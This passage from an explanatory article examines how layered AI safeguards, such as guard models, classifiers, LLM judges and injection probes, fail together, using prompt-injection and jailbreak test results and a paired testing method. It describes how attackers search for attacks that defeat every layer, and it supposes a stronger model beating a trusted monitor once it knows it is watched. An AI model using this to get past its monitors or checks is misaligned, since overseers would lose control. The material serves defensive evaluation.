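A safeguard can block many attacks and still add little protection. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated their test on Llama 2, one safeguard blocked 514 of the 800 prompts. Most of those prompts would have failed anyway, so whether the final answer was harmful was almost the same with and without the safeguard (a correlation of 0.965).

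Yang found the same with screens for agent actions. Adding rules about cloud services to a pattern-matching layer cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught none of the dangerous actions that any combination of three language model judges had let through. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7% of dangerous actions on its own, caught a few of them. A layer's own miss rate is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it adds to the other layers.

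As for unrelated failures, Yang converts a joint failure rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it:

equivalent layers = ln(joint failure rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate failure rates)

The guard and model in the worked example would count as two layers if their failures were unrelated, but as 1.44 layers with a phi of 0.33. Yang's pairs of language model judges counted as 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and all four judges together counted as only 1.65. These figures treat an action that a judge refers to a human as a miss. Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. One judge combined with pattern-matching rules counted as 1.86 to 2.09 layers.

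A guard and the model it protects are usually both language models, so they may be more like two judges than like a judge and a set of rules. If more capable models make more similar mistakes, upgrading both won't necessarily help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that if every pair of judges has the same positive error correlation, there is a limit to how much independent evidence they can provide, however many judges are added. At a correlation of 0.33, the average of any number of verdicts is no more reliable than the average of three independent ones.

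However, Yang's rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a collection about cloud systems and infrastructure, which they weren't written for. Even if a layer with that miss rate fails independently of its partner, it lets through about half of what the partner misses. Yang found no correlation between the rules' failures and the judges', but had too little data to rule out a substantial one.

Developers sometimes try to keep layers from failing on the same attacks by having each layer read something different. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a mode for agents in which probes check incoming material for injections and a separate classifier checks outgoing actions, "so that the two layers fail independently". This should help, but it can't guarantee independence. If an injection looks like a normal part of the user's task, the probes might miss it and the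 classifier might allow the resulting action.

In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.70% of the time without safeguards and never with both layers on, across 129 environments. There are no separate results for each layer, so the tests can't show whether the layers failed independently.

### Layers that affect each other

Even a correct figure for the overlap in vulnerabilities can lead to a wrong estimate of how well the complete system is protected, because one layer can change the inputs another receives.

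Anthropic found an example while testing prompt injections on Fable 5.1 as a coding agent. A cybersecurity classifier flagged about 64% of the requests, and the older Opus 4.8 answered those instead. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered, so every successful attack was against Opus 4.8. The classifier, a safeguard against misuse, had exposed the system to the older model's weakness to injections. The flagged requests may also have contained stronger attacks, so the older model may not explain the whole difference.

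Alotaibi and Ahmed compared attacks on a complete stack of six safeguards, without the guard model, with a prediction from tests of each safeguard alone. The prediction was 47.3%, the share of harmful requests for which an attack had succeeded against every safeguard in those separate tests. When they attacked the six together, they succeeded on 57.3% of the requests.

Much of that gap probably comes from luck in the attacks rather than from interactions. Their attack succeeded on 74% of requests when the model had no safeguards, and two such runs correlated at 0.620. By the formula for joint failure, both runs would succeed on only about 67% of requests, even without safeguards. Counting only the requests on which every separate run succeeds therefore makes a stack look safer than it is, and this bias grows with the number of runs.

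More layers also mean more false positives. The full stack of seven layers, including the guard model, let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with 3.0% for the guard alone, a difference well within the noise. But the stack refused 83% of harmless prompts in a test set, compared with 26% for the guard alone and 8% for the model with no safeguards. Overlap helps here, because two guards that wrongly flag the same harmless requests block fewer in total than two guards that flag different ones.

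### Attackers who search for the overlap

At a joint failure rate of 2%, someone trying attacks at random would need 50 attempts on average to find one that works. With a phi of 0.33, they would need about 17. The frequency of shared failures matters less to a determined attacker than whether they can find one with acceptable effort.

Attackers' success also depends on what they can test on. Suppose attackers keep only the attacks, out of the 1,000 in the example, that worked in their own tests. The table gives the share of the attacks they keep that would defeat the guarded system.

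| What the attacker tests on | Unrelated failures | Phi of 0.33 | Nested weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Protected model only | 20% | 60% | 100% |
| Guard only | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reducing the overlap helps a great deal against attackers who ignore the guard or who can test only on the guard. Against an attacker who can test on both, it only makes the search longer. (Real attackers also write new attacks, so the percentages are only a guide.)

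Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how much the attacker's approach matters. Of 100 prompts developed on Vicuna without accounting for the guard, 76 worked on Vicuna alone and one worked with the guard on. When the same automated attack accounted for both models, three of 100 prompts worked with the guard on, so the guard still looked nearly unbeatable.

A different automated attack, again with access to both models, succeeded 22% of the time against Vicuna alone and 19% of the time with the guard on. The guarded attack used about a thirtieth as much search, but it started with prompts from the unguarded one. Even so, the guard barely reduced this attack's success rate, although it had cut another attack's from 74% to 3%.

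None of these attacks was tuned on the guard alone. Attacks tuned that way may often fail on the protected model, just as the images Shi and colleagues tuned on one guard rarely fooled another.

Anthropic's coding tests show the difference between making successful attacks rarer and making them impossible to find. Gray Swan's automated attacker attempted prompt injection 200 times in each of 40 scenarios. The table compares the results with and without the probes that check incoming material.

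| Model and attacker | Attempts that succeed: no probes → probes | Scenarios with a success: no probes → probes |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, earlier attacker | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger attacker | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 |
| Opus 5, earlier attacker | 2.68% → 0.39% | 27 → 11 |
| Opus 5, stronger attacker | 90.93% → 18.21% | 40 → 40 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped about four fifths of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, but barely changed the number of scenarios with at least one success. With 200 independent attempts, a success rate of 0.35% per attempt gives the attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic considers this test highly permissive, because Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, and in practice repeated attempts would raise the risk of detection.

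The attacker can also be the protected model. In trusted monitoring, a weaker but more trusted model monitors a stronger one. The monitor's average detection rate can overstate how well it performs against a stronger model that has information that it is being monitored.

### How a safety case can avoid assuming independence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets one out for a hypothetical developer. The developer tests its safeguards together rather than multiplying the miss rates of separate layers. A red team (people hired to attack the system) tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests while refusal training and the input and output classifiers are all working. The result is a curve that relates the time each person spends to the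 number of requests they get answered.

The developer tests account bans separately because constant bans would disrupt the main test. The system notifies red-team members when it would have banned them, and the developer adds the delay each ban would have caused. A second team estimates that delay by trying to get around identity checks. Because the bans still depend on what happened in the main test, this method requires much weaker assumptions than multiplying two failure rates.

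Another model uses the curve to estimate how many people would give up before causing harm. It assumes that different people's attempts at misuse are independent, rather than that the layers are. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false, though they think developers can make all the assumptions conservative. A universal jailbreak, which works on any harmful request, would be a clear problem for the independence assumption if someone posted it online, because one person's discovery would then help everybody.

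Clymer and colleagues therefore simulate a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their settings, which are only illustrative, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable threshold, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. They say the argument works poorly for harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly.

### A paired test

A deployer who wants to know how much a guard and a protected model overlap needs to run the same attacks on both, alone and together:

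1. Collect separate sets of attacks developed on the protected model, on the guard, and on both.
2. Send every attack to the protected model several times with the guard off, and judge the answers.
3. Give the guard the same attacks, or those same answers if it reads outputs, and record its verdicts without blocking anything.
4. Send every attack to the complete system with all its safeguards on.
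5. Do the same with harmless requests, to measure the cost in false positives.

The second and third steps fill in the four-cell table, which gives the joint failure rate for each set. The fourth step tests whether the complete system fails at that rate.

The deployer can judge whether the guard makes a difference with McNemar's test, which uses only the attacks whose result changes when the guard is added. In one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's comparisons, 43 attempts succeeded only without a safeguard and 15 only with it. If the safeguard had no effect, a split at least that uneven would happen about three times in 10,000.

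The deployer needs to repeat the unguarded runs even if the model always picks the most likely next token. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent 700 prompts again with that setting, and 6.3% of the responses still differed. The deployer should also record which model handled each request. In 50 of 112 batches in Yang's study, the provider used a different version of one judge than the one requested.

It helps to check first that the protected model sometimes obeys attacks and usually answers harmless requests. If it refuses nearly everything, there will be too few failures to measure any overlap.

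The test also needs to be large. If 20 of 1,000 attacks defeat both models, the 95% confidence interval for the joint failure rate is about 1.3% to 3.1%. Even finding no joint failures leaves some uncertainty. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack on Llama 2 withstood all 300 attempts, but the true attack success rate could still be about 1%.
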